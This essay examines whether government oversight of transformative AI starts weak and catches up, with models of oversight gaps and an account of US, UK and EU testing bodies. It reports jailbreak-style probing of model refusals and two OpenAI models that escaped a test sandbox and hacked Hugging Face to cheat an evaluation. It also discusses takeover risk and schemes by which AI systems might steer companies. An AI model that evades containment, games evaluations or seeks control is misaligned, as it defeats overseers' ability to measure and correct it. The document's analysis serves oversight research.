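# Government oversight when transformative AI first arrives: does it start weak and improve?

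## The claim and the terms it uses

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some researchers expect it within a few years, others around the middle of the century. A large body of writing on AI risk is about whether governments will be able to oversee it when it comes. Oversight here means finding out what the most capable systems can do, setting rules for the companies that build them, and stopping a company or a system that endangers the public.

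Some people argue that governments will be least ready when transformative AI first arrives, because they will have few experts, untried laws and no experience of anything like it. Over the following years, they will hire staff, pass laws and learn. On this view, the danger is greatest at the start, and a society that survives the first years can expect the risk to fall. Opponents reply that later institutions may do no better, because regulators may come to serve the industry, AI that speeds up its own development may advance faster than regulators can respond, and emergencies may remove the checks that make oversight work.

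### Three premises

The argument needs three premises:

1. Oversight is weak when transformative AI first arrives.
2. Oversight grows stronger afterward.
3. Oversight grows faster than the danger does.

People who make the argument often leave the third premise unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it. Suppose that when transformative AI arrives, a government has 20 specialists to watch two AI systems capable of mass harm. Five years later it has 200 specialists and 200 such systems. The first two premises are true of this government, yet the number of specialists per system has fallen from ten to one. Safety depends on the oversight gap, which is how far the danger AI systems could pose exceeds what government can detect, understand and stop. That gap can widen even while oversight improves every year.

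*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay by two legal scholars on how to govern transformative AI, comes close to the third premise. They think it plausible that a richer society with more intelligence available would be more willing to pay to avert catastrophe, so catastrophic risk might fall as the economy grows. They don't estimate how fast either would change, and a society willing to spend the money would still have to build an agency that works.

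### State capacity and its parts

Winter and Bullock's own definition of transformative AI covers any transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Both definitions are based on AI's effects on the world, whereas superintelligence is defined by ability, as AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A superintelligent system that runs only inside one company's data center has not yet transformed anything. Many systems that are merely competent might transform a good deal once hospitals, banks and armies adopt them.

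State capacity is a government's ability to learn what is happening, decide what to do, and carry out its decisions. For AI it has four parts. Expertise means staff who can, for example, design a test that shows whether a model would help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. Legal authority means laws that let those staff require the test or forbid a release. Access to information means access to unreleased models, safety records and accident reports, most of which private companies hold. Enforcement requires fines large enough to matter to a company, courts that act quickly, and some way to respond when the developer is abroad or copies of the model have already spread.

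None of these is much use alone. For example, excellent testers who have no right to see a model before its release will learn what it can do only when everyone else does. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) draws a similar lesson from the OECD's index of national AI policies, that a country's readiness depends on several things together and no single law or technology program supplies it.

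The parts also develop at different speeds, which makes the second premise harder to assess than it looks. A legislature can create legal authority with one vote, but Winter and Bullock point out that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing flexible powers takes years. An agency also usually learns how far its powers reach only by using them and defending them in court. A government could therefore improve three of the parts and remain ineffective because of the fourth.

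### The pacing problem

Regulatory lag is the time between when a technology creates a need for oversight and when working oversight is in place. The European Union's AI Act is a recent example. Tekla Emborg, in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), recalled that the European Commission's original 2021 proposal dealt with AI systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. ChatGPT then reached 100 million users in two months. In December 2023, in the last weeks of negotiation, the EU's institutions were still arguing over how to treat the most capable general models.

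Legal scholars call law's tendency to fall behind technology the pacing problem. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects the arguments that this problem exists, and Gary Marchant's chapter gives two causes. One is that lawmakers write laws as if conditions won't change. When the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, it tied a series of increasingly strict requirements to the ozone standard then in force, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard regularly. The agency changed the standard seven years later, and the series of requirements no longer made sense.

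The other cause is that legal institutions have become slower. Agencies must do more analysis before issuing a rule, legislatures leave statutes unrevised for years or decades, and lawsuits take a long time. Marchant's evidence consists mainly of examples of such delays, along with growth curves for computing and biology and the opinions of experts in several fields. It shows that lags are common, but not how long they typically last or how often they do serious harm.

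The pacing problem supports the first premise well but the other two rather poorly. If institutions are slowing down while technology accelerates, oversight may improve after arrival and still fall further behind. Peter French expected this in his foreword to the same volume, warning that law would end up an irrelevant antique if the lag increased. Anyone who cites this literature to show that governments will be unprepared when transformative AI first arrives has to explain why the same forces would stop holding oversight back afterward.

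### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described a related difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A new technology is easy to control because few people depend on it and its design is still open, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is so much a part of the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive.

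The mechanism behind the second half of the claim is lock-in. In the introduction to the volume by Marchant and colleagues, Andrew Askland explains that a technology becomes connected to other technical and economic systems until significant change is difficult or impossible, even where a different path would plainly have been better at the start. For example, a regulator that finds a dangerous flaw in an AI model used by a handful of testers can ask the company to withdraw it. If hospitals and payment systems run on that model, withdrawing it also does damage, and the regulator will face opposition from every organization that would be harmed. If the developer has published the model for download, withdrawing it may no longer be possible.

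Oversight may not improve steadily after transformative AI arrives. A government's expertise and information probably increase with time and experience, but its power to enforce its decisions may decline over the same years. Useful oversight needs both knowledge and power, so it could peak partway through, or the loss of power could cancel the gain in knowledge altogether.

Rules can also become hard to change. Xavier discusses the "evidence dilemma" described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence. Governments that act early may entrench weak or badly aimed measures, but waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed in the meantime. As an example of early regulation, Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 US law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. They think the government's hands-off treatment of the early internet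 looks better in hindsight. A short lag is therefore not automatically good, because the third premise requires oversight that works, and hasty rules can delay it.

Collingridge's dilemma describes a tendency that governments can weaken. Testing systems before release gives them some knowledge early, and requiring operators to be able to switch a system off preserves some control later. How much these measures achieve for AI is an open question. Because of the dilemma, anyone who claims that oversight improves over time has to argue for it.

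### Jasanoff's objection

Some scholars reject the picture of a race between technology and law. Sheila Jasanoff, who works in science and technology studies, the field that examines how science and society affect each other, argued in *Making Order* (2007) that law and science are deeply enmeshed. She wrote that a researcher can learn as much about how scientific knowledge comes into being from patent litigation or evidentiary hearings as from laboratories. *Law, Science, and Technology*, an overview of her research, lists ideas of proof, invention, ownership and acceptable risk among the things law shapes, along with the conditions in which people make discoveries. The abstract for the University of Oxford's *Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26* starts from the same "co-productionist" position, in which law, science and technology jointly settle what a society regards as stable and desirable.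 On that view, people misread how modern societies work when they assume that facts and artifacts come first and norms follow.

AI fits this account fairly well. Copyright law affects which texts a company can safely train on, liability law affects how much it tests before it sells, and trade-secret law affects what outsiders may see. These laws all predate the first AI statutes, so government oversight will not start from zero when transformative AI first arrives. Jasanoff also notes that legal processes create demand for new kinds of expertise. A duty to report accidents, for instance, gives both companies and agencies a reason to employ accident investigators.

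The objection refutes the idea that lag is a natural fact, but not the narrower claim that a particular danger can appear several years before an agency with the staff, powers and information to deal with it begins work. That gap is real even if earlier law helped to produce the danger. The objection does change the status of the first premise, because how weak oversight is when transformative AI arrives depends partly on choices that legislatures and courts make beforehand, including choices on matters that nobody at the time calls AI policy.

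### When first arrival happens

All three premises refer to "first arrival" as if it had a date, which it may not. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, contrast artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches or beats people across a wide range of tasks, with the atomic bomb. An explosion left no doubt that the bomb worked, and its effects were immediate. They argue that no test result would settle the matter for AGI in the same way, because its effects depend on products, training and reorganization that spread over decades. They point out that annual growth during the industrial revolution averaged below 3 percent and was remarkable for how long it lasted. In their view, people could say only in retrospect that a given system had marked the arrival of AGI.

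The point applies even more strongly to transformative AI, which is defined by its effects. Its first arrival is better understood as a period, from the first systems that could have those effects to the time when the effects are obvious. If the period lasts twenty years and the danger is spread across it, governments can learn as they go. But the danger might come near the beginning, from a few systems inside a few companies, before much shows up in economic statistics. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this because they think people decide how much power to give a capable system. They accept that they could be wrong about AI improving itself without limit, and they want early warning systems for it. Toner (2026) sensibly advises anyone who predicts a sudden change to name the milestone they expect to set it off, such as the full automation of AI research.

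Forecasters disagree by decades about when the period will begin. Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI models on human ratings and later led AI safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In November 2026 he opened a series of public lectures in Toronto by claiming a high risk of AI takeover within three years (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in control, and that a person could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, introduced him and told the audience that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). In an interview a few days later, Christiano put the risk of takeover over the next year nearer to 10 percent than to 1 percent (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026).

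The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates. In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). It asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists, by a demanding standard: a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses an earlier milestone, which falls between these two views in time. Its "automated coder" is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

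| Forecaster | Event | Assumption | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, quoted by Wells | AI takeover within three years | Development as fast as possible | About even odds |
| Christiano, interviewed by Patel | Superintelligence within a year | No slowdown | About 1 in 3 |
| One forecaster in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | Automated coder by January 2030 | As fast as is technically feasible | 60% |
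| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | Panel majority agrees AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | Median 2050; 25% by 2039 |
| Superforecasters in the same survey | Panel majority agrees AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | Median 2047 |
| Experts in the same survey | AI matters as much as agriculture, or more, by 2040 | None | 35% on average |

These are forecasts of different events. A superintelligence that its developer never sold would not count as AGI under the institute's definition, however dangerous it was, and Christiano's even odds assume that nobody slows down. The survey's median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century, to which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance. Taken at face value, the two medians together imply only about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. The event in the last row is the closest to transformative AI as defined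 here, and it is forecast to come considerably sooner than the AGI median suggests.

Different definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Someone who gives superintelligence a one-in-three chance within a year cannot also think AGI is most likely a generation away. The panel may have underestimated the pace of progress. Its median expert expected the length of software tasks that AI completes with 80 percent success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours in May, before the survey had closed. Christiano speaks only for himself, and he said that much of the three-year risk lies toward the end of that period.

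The date matters to the timing argument because agencies change slowly. If transformative AI begins to arrive by 2029, governments will mostly have the officials, statutes and testing arrangements of 2026, and we can check the first premise, starting with how many qualified people the testing units employ. Christiano thinks risk assessment and governance are probably "not mature enough to notice when things are starting to go off the rails". If transformative AI arrives closer to 2050, governments would have more than two decades to build capable agencies, or to build them and let them decay. Present weakness would then be little evidence of weakness at arrival, and the first premise would be a forecast.

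## When a lag in oversight makes first arrival the most dangerous time

A small model makes the third premise, that oversight grows faster than danger, more exact. We can use it to work out when weak early oversight makes danger peak at the start. The model is only an illustration, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

### A fixed lag

Let D be the danger that AI systems could pose, and suppose that D doubles every d months. Let O be the amount of danger that government oversight can handle. If oversight trails danger by L months, government can handle today the level of danger that existed L months ago. The oversight gap in this model is the ratio D/O, which equals the growth in danger over the last L months, or 2^(L/d). A gap of 1 means that government can handle all of the current danger, while a gap of 8 means that the danger is eight times what government can handle.

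With a lag of 18 months, the gap depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Danger doubles every | Doublings in 18 months | Oversight gap | Lag that would hold the gap at 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.5 | 2.8 | 18 months |
| 6 months | 3 | 8 | 9 months |
| 3 months | 6 | 64 | 4.5 months |

The agency is equally slow in every row. When danger grows four times as fast, the gap becomes about 23 times as large, and the agency would have to work four times as fast to keep the gap at its original size.

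In practice L also has several parts. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), an article about robots that run on general AI models, divides the delay into the time it takes to observe a change, the time institutions take to respond, and the time it takes to adjust who gains and who loses. Suppose an 18-month lag consists of six months to notice a problem and twelve to act on it. Halving the time to notice cuts the lag to 15 months and, if danger doubles every six months, reduces the gap from 8 to 5.7. That may well be easier than making a legislature act faster.

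If danger grows steadily and oversight follows with a constant lag, the gap between them stays constant too. A gap of 8 on the day transformative AI arrives is still 8 ten years later. So even a long regulatory lag is not enough by itself to make arrival the most dangerous time. For the gap to peak at arrival, either the lag must shorten afterward or the danger must grow more slowly. If AI development speeds up at arrival and the lag stays the same, the gap will widen.

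### How fast oversight has to grow

If oversight doubles every m months instead of trailing danger by a fixed lag, a gap of G at arrival becomes G × 2^(t/d − t/m) after t months. The gap shrinks only if m is smaller than d. It therefore peaks at arrival only if oversight grows faster than danger from then on, which is the third premise.

The next table starts from a gap of 4 and assumes that danger doubles every six months.

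| Oversight doubles every | At arrival | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| 6 months | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 months | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 12 months in the first year, then 4 months | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

In the top row, oversight quadruples in two years, but danger grows sixteenfold, so the gap widens from 4 to 16. A minister could still truthfully tell parliament that the country had never been better at overseeing AI.

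When oversight doubles every four months, the gap falls to 2 after one year, and government catches up after two years. If oversight were measured by staff numbers, an agency with 20 specialists at arrival would need 160 a year later and 1,280 the year after. Agencies rarely grow that fast, so most of the improvement would have to come from better tools, new legal powers or help from AI itself.

The bottom row is perhaps closest to what people mean when they say that governments will learn. Hiring and legislation take time, so oversight improves slowly at first and quickly later. In this case, the worst moment comes a year after arrival, when oversight begins to grow faster than danger.

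Experts who have considered this tend to expect something like the top row. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, most respondents expected AI to develop too fast for governments' capacity to regulate it over the next decade, although they thought this very undesirable. These are opinions about a trend, and nobody has measured either growth rate in units of danger.

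Oversight may also grow in jumps. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a large accident or a credible near miss could change public opinion, liability law and regulatory thresholds so much that further steps toward superintelligence become politically or commercially infeasible, though economic and military competition between countries might override that. But a jump has a lasting effect only if it also stops the danger from growing or permanently speeds up the growth of oversight. Suppose danger doubles every six months, oversight doubles every twelve, and an accident leads a government to quadruple its oversight. The ratio of danger to oversight returns to its old level in two years.

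In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason to expect rapid early improvement, at least on the technical side. He supposes that safety research makes only moderate progress before human-level AI exists, because researchers cannot yet study the system that matters. Once they can, progress is very fast for some weeks or months and still fast for about a year. It then returns to roughly its old pace for several years and finally becomes very slow, as researchers run out of tractable problems.

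A burst of this kind can produce an early peak followed by a false recovery. In an example that again starts with a gap of 4, danger doubles every six months, while oversight doubles every two months for the first half year and every twelve months after that. The gap falls to 1 after six months, and officials might reasonably conclude that the worst is over, but two years later it is back at 4. Bostrom's burst also depends on a deliberate pause, in which developers have the system but hold back from deploying it widely. If they go straight on to a stronger model, researchers have to start again with a new system. People with access to the system learn the most, so a government benefits fully only if its own testers have access.

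### The worst year and the total risk

"The most dangerous time" can mean the year with the highest risk or the period that contains most of the risk, and these can differ. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened so far. The area under a graph of the hazard rate over time is the cumulative risk, H, and the probability of surviving the whole period is e^(−H).

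Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent in the first year after arrival and 1 percent in each of the next fifty years. The first year is ten times as dangerous as any other, yet a society that survives it still has about a 40 percent chance of catastrophe over the following fifty. If the risk instead starts at 10 percent and halves every year, the total over all time is only about 19 percent, and more than half of that comes in the first year. A society that gets through the early years is therefore fairly safe only if the risk keeps falling, as in the second case.

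Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if the hazard rate never drops below some fixed positive level, however low, catastrophe is certain in the long run. In their example, which closely resembles D/O, the hazard rate is a technology level, (1 + t)^k, divided by the growing effect of safety measures, (1 + t)^2. Cumulative risk is finite when k is below 1 and infinite when k is above 1.

If k = 0.5, the hazard falls quickly enough that cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If k = 1.5, safety measures still grow faster than technology, and the hazard is still highest at the start and falls every year, but it falls so slowly that cumulative risk is infinite and survival is impossible. So all three premises of the timing argument can be true, and danger can peak on the first day, yet humanity can still be doomed later. In the exponential model above, this problem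 does not arise as long as oversight keeps its faster growth rate and hazard is proportional to the gap. It would arise if improvement slowed, as Bostrom expects safety research to do.

The distinction also matters for practical rules. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that government cap the existential risk each company may create, for example at 1 percent a month, with independent assessors estimating the risk. A cap removes the peak, but one company that stayed at 1 percent a month would create about an 11 percent risk over a year and 45 percent over five. That might be acceptable during a short transition, given the alternatives, but not as a permanent arrangement.

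When harm is irreversible, the early years matter more because an earlier catastrophe takes away more years. A catastrophe in the first year of fifty takes away all fifty, while one in the last year takes away only that year. The order of the years doesn't affect the chance of surviving all of them. A year with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe followed by one with a 1 percent risk is as survivable as the reverse.

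An irreversible catastrophe also stops oversight from improving. After a data leak or a bank failure, officials hold an inquiry and write better rules, but they could not do this after a permanent loss of human control. When a society can recover from the harm, early failures may even be useful, because governments learn what to look for while the stakes are still moderate.

*The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a further reason to focus on early dangers. Only people alive before the first transformation can prepare for it. People can still work on later dangers afterwards, when more of them will probably be paying attention and they may have AI to help. This is a good argument for working on early dangers now, but it doesn't show that those dangers are larger.

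### A peak at the end of the transition

When risk peaks also depends on which system counts as the first arrival. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an 18-month transition that begins with the automated coder and ends with AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan takes the transition's length and a 75 percent probability of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and says the numbers are not estimates. Other forecasters put the probability far lower.

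In this scenario the hazard rate rises from 0.0047 a month at the start to 1.20 at the end. (A hazard rate can exceed 1 because it is not a probability.) A month at the starting rate carries about a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe, and a month at the final rate about 70 percent. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. Safety research progresses throughout, and by the end it has cut the hazard to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be. Without it, the hazard would have grown roughly 1,200-fold.

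Gan built this shape into the scenario by assuming that hazard rises exponentially with capability, so the scenario is no evidence that real danger would follow the same path. It does show how much the answer depends on which milestone counts as arrival. The first months are the safest if arrival means the automated coder, but the danger peaks on arrival if that means AI that dominates human experts. Gan also counts no danger after that later milestone, assuming that an expert-level AI still under control could help make its successors safe.

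Delay affects the two kinds of danger in Gan's model differently. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) explains the distinction, which comes from Bostrom. State risk accumulates while society remains in a vulnerable condition, such as having a dangerous model in use. Step risk comes with a particular transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. Slower development gives a government more time to prepare for the next step, but it also lengthens exposure to existing systems. Delay is worthwhile if oversight and safety research improve enough in that time to make up for the added exposure.

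### Cotton-Barratt's safety tax

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who co-wrote Forethought's essay, has argued that the peak comes some way after human-level AI. His argument uses the idea of a safety tax, which he develops in *Safety tax functions* (2024). The tax is the amount people must invest in making a technology safe, as a share of what they invest in making it more capable. At a 10 percent tax, a developer that spends a billion dollars on capability must spend another hundred million on safety.

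The required tax changes as a technology advances. Some problems have a lasting solution. Once builders have fire-resistant materials, for example, they can use them in much larger buildings at little extra cost. Other problems, such as computer security, need continual work because each new system can be attacked in new ways. Cotton-Barratt expects most dangerous technologies to involve both kinds of problem, so that the required tax peaks while people solve the main problems and then falls to a lower permanent level. He says there could also be several peaks, or none above the permanent level.

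Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, applies this to existential danger from AI. He thinks the required tax is low for early human-level systems because they have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. Such a system would struggle to build an independent base of power. It could not easily set up a secret AI laboratory to compete with the leading ones, which have vast computing power and large organizations. It might try to steer a leading company from the inside, but companies that know this can look for it and can shut the system down.

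He expects the tax to have fallen by the time strong superintelligence arrives, because researchers, including moderately superintelligent AI systems, will have worked out much of the theory of how to build minds that think safely. They will also have had practice, because the systems that came just before were dangerous enough to require it.

The danger peaks in between, with mild to moderate superintelligence. These systems are strong enough to be a serious threat, and the methods for making them safe are still immature. This is also when AI is most likely to automate some kinds of research far ahead of others. Cotton-Barratt suspects that AI will automate capability research first, because gains in capability are easier to measure than gains in safety. Safety research may also need a kind of philosophical judgment that AI acquires late.

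Most of these steps concern technical alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. These include the claims about automating research, metrics, and the theory of safe minds. The claim that companies can catch a scheming system concerns their internal security, which a government could require and inspect. Only two points concern coordination between companies or governments. Cotton-Barratt expects the dangers of particular technical approaches to be much clearer by the time of strong superintelligence, which would make it easier to agree to devote resources to safety. He also thinks AI might improve people's ability to coordinate, which would help if it happened before the peak.

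So the argument gives only limited support to the view that governments will be weakest when it matters most. It predicts a temporary period of high danger, but the danger falls afterward mainly because alignment gets easier. It could fall even if governments learned nothing, and it could stay high under excellent governments if alignment stayed hard. The argument also puts the peak in danger after human-level AI, which gives governments some time to prepare. They might have five years or five months, depending on how quickly AI advances once it can do AI research.

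Cotton-Barratt says he is not very confident in this picture. The low starting point covers only existential danger. The risk of other catastrophes could peak earlier, because a human-level system could help a terrorist grow a virus without having a power base of its own. The decline at the end is harder to rely on, because it depends partly on honest safety research by moderately superintelligent systems, which he considers the most dangerous. He also accepts that a new type of AI could make earlier safety methods obsolete, though he expects some general lessons to still apply.

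The height of the peak is also uncertain. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a later forum post, suggests that developers could reserve expensive, very safe AI agents for the less than 1 percent of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If those agents cost twenty times as much to run and handled 1 percent of tasks, total costs would rise by only about 19 percent. This works only if someone can tell in advance which tasks are dangerous.

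### What the model leaves out

A single number for danger leaves out a lot of information. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use a similar idea, the "capability-control gap", but treat it as conceptual shorthand because capability and control have no common scale. They recommend separate requirements for different kinds of failure, since an average can conceal a fatal weakness in one area. For example, a government might be well prepared for cyberattacks but helpless against engineered viruses, and hiring more cybersecurity staff would improve its overall score without making anyone safer from a pandemic. They also note that a widening gap can be tolerable if the margin of safety was wide to begin with, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe.

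Their gap is also a difference, capability minus control, while the model above uses a ratio, and this affects when the peak comes. Suppose danger starts at 4 and doubles every six months, while oversight starts at 1 and doubles every four. The ratio of danger to oversight falls from the first day. The difference is 3 at arrival, rises to about 9.5 after 17 months, and reaches zero only at two years. The ratio is the better measure if the fraction of dangerous activity an agency can cover is what matters, and the peak is then at arrival. If each unwatched system adds its own chance of disaster, the difference is better, and the peak comes at about 17 months. I see no general reason to prefer either measure.

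Danger can also grow while the best AI systems stay the same. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Li Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed between two rival countries, one six months behind the other. At the start, the country behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years, it would need only 5.7 months, because computing power keeps growing during the pause. A government that takes eight months to detect and respond to a secret advance would therefore act in time at the start of the pause but too late two years in.

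Developers, other institutions and technical safeguards also provide safety, and Sienicki and Sienicki count them as part of control. If companies' own safeguards stopped three quarters of the danger, a government with a gap of 4 could deal with the rest. Outside evaluators can also find problems that a small agency would miss. But these protections may weaken as government oversight improves. A company under pressure from a competitor might cut its testing in the same year that the national testing body doubles its staff, and total protection could then fall.

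Finally, the model assumes that more oversight always helps, but Bostrom lists ways a badly designed pause or regulation could do harm. Companies might put their effort into paperwork that doesn't reduce the real risks, which he calls "safety theater". Work might move to less careful developers or into secret military programs. A pause that came too early might make people unwilling to support another when they needed it. In Gan's model of rival countries, a cap on monthly risk in the leading country lowers the chance that its own AI causes a catastrophe but raises the chance of one worldwide. The cap slows the leader late in the transition, when AI is most capable, and lets a rival with weaker safety research catch up. This result depends on Gan's assumptions about the rival, but if they hold, a government can become better at controlling its own companies and still leave its citizens in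 more danger.

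## How governments gain the expertise to test advanced AI

The growth rates in the last section represent ordinary administrative work: hiring specialists, paying for computers, and persuading companies to hand over unreleased models. A government that can't do this work has to rely on what developers say their models can do.

Most of the publicly visible work takes place in three testing bodies. The American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration has renamed it twice, first to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then to its current name. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science,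 Innovation and Technology. The European Union's AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, evaluates general-purpose models and enforces the AI Act's rules on them.

### What testers do

According to its list of research areas, AISI studies how much AI systems help with cyberattacks, how well safeguards prevent misuse, and whether systems behave as their developers intend. It also studies whether a system could do AI research on its own, copy itself, or evade attempts to control it.

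To test a model's hacking ability, a team might build a replica of a company's network, give the model common hacking tools, and record how far it gets. The team then looks for prompts that get past the model's refusals, because a criminal would do the same.

A single failed attempt is weak evidence that a model can't do something. Suppose a model can complete a particular attack about once in every 50 tries. A team that runs it ten times has an 82 percent chance of seeing no success, and needs about 150 runs to bring that chance down to 5 percent, while a criminal group can keep trying until it succeeds. Repeating tests of long tasks, in which the model works for hours, therefore takes a lot of computing power, and a body that can't afford it will tend to underestimate what models can do.

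A model may also undermine the test. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment. They used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the evaluation. Testers need containment strong enough to prevent this and enough skill to notice when a score is misleadingly high or low.

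Developers are often the first to use the test results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the safety documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. AISI also briefs ministers and allied governments, and gives away Inspect, testing software that other researchers can build on.

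Governments publish some of their test results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) when it was released in June 2026. Its overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its hacking abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Governments can use such comparisons to estimate how soon after a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model anyone will be able to download a model that has it. Here the gap was about six months for general ability and four for hacking.

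The assessment appeared on July 8, 22 days after the model's release. By then, nobody could have recalled the model. Testers don't need permission to study an open-weight model, but they usually start too late to prevent its release. They can start testing a closed model earlier if the company lets them.

### People, computers and access

Few people can design these tests well, and AI companies want to hire them too. At a House hearing in July 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that evaluation experts are especially hard to recruit because they can easily earn more in the private sector. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he wanted talented people to come for "tours of duty" and agreed that this would take more money. In March, CAISI had already invited AI experts to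 express interest in working there (Smith, 2026, *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*).

When the AI industry booms, competition with AI companies can raise the cost of specialists, so a testing body with a fixed budget can employ fewer of them. For example, if a specialist cost $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, an annual budget of $10 million would pay for 40 specialists and leave nothing for computers. If competition raised the cost to $500,000, the same budget would pay for 20.

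Short tours of duty are a sensible way to bring in people who know how the newest models work, which career officials might not. But when these people leave after a year or two, the agency loses what they learned about the companies and past tests. People who expect to return to industry may also hesitate to offend it, which is one route to regulatory capture.

Recruits from industry can also be politically vulnerable. In April 2026, CAISI hired Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, as its director. The White House removed him four days later, and Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic, even though work at a leading AI company is about the best preparation for the job. In Britain, by contrast, AISI's chief technology officer came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI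 and Google DeepMind.

The British and American bodies probably differ most in their access to computing power. Britain's AISI has priority access to part of the country's public supercomputing program, which is worth more than £1.5 billion. The whole annual budget of its American counterpart, CAISI, would buy very little of the computing power that a leading AI company uses.

Both bodies rely on companies' consent to see models before release. AISI says it gets this access and also learns how companies develop their models by collaborating closely with them. CAISSI's mandate, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, is to establish voluntary agreements with developers. Such agreements work while both sides benefit, but a company that is racing a competitor to market or expects a bad result has a reason to shorten testing.

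Some tests also require security clearances. Staff may need classified information to assess whether a model could help someone build a chemical weapon, or to compare its hacking skills with a foreign state's. According to NIST's page, CAISI leads unclassified evaluations only. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that made the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, responsible for a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, noted in a letter to the White House that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share results with developers and researchers. Clearances give testers access to more information, but fewer people can then check or use their findings.

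### CAISSI's year

The American body had plenty of talent in 2026 but lacked money, authority and a settled leadership. Transformer says many people consider its technical staff some of the strongest in Washington, and in July they included Paul Christiano as head of AI safety.

Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In a later letter, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) called this a resignation in one paragraph and an ouster in another. The department confirmed the departure on July 20, the day before OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and CAISSI still had no permanent head in November.

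CAISSI also became less open. In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website that described testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments of models. Budd objected that publishing findings helps other researchers, and that CAISSI's published work on security flaws in Chinese models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

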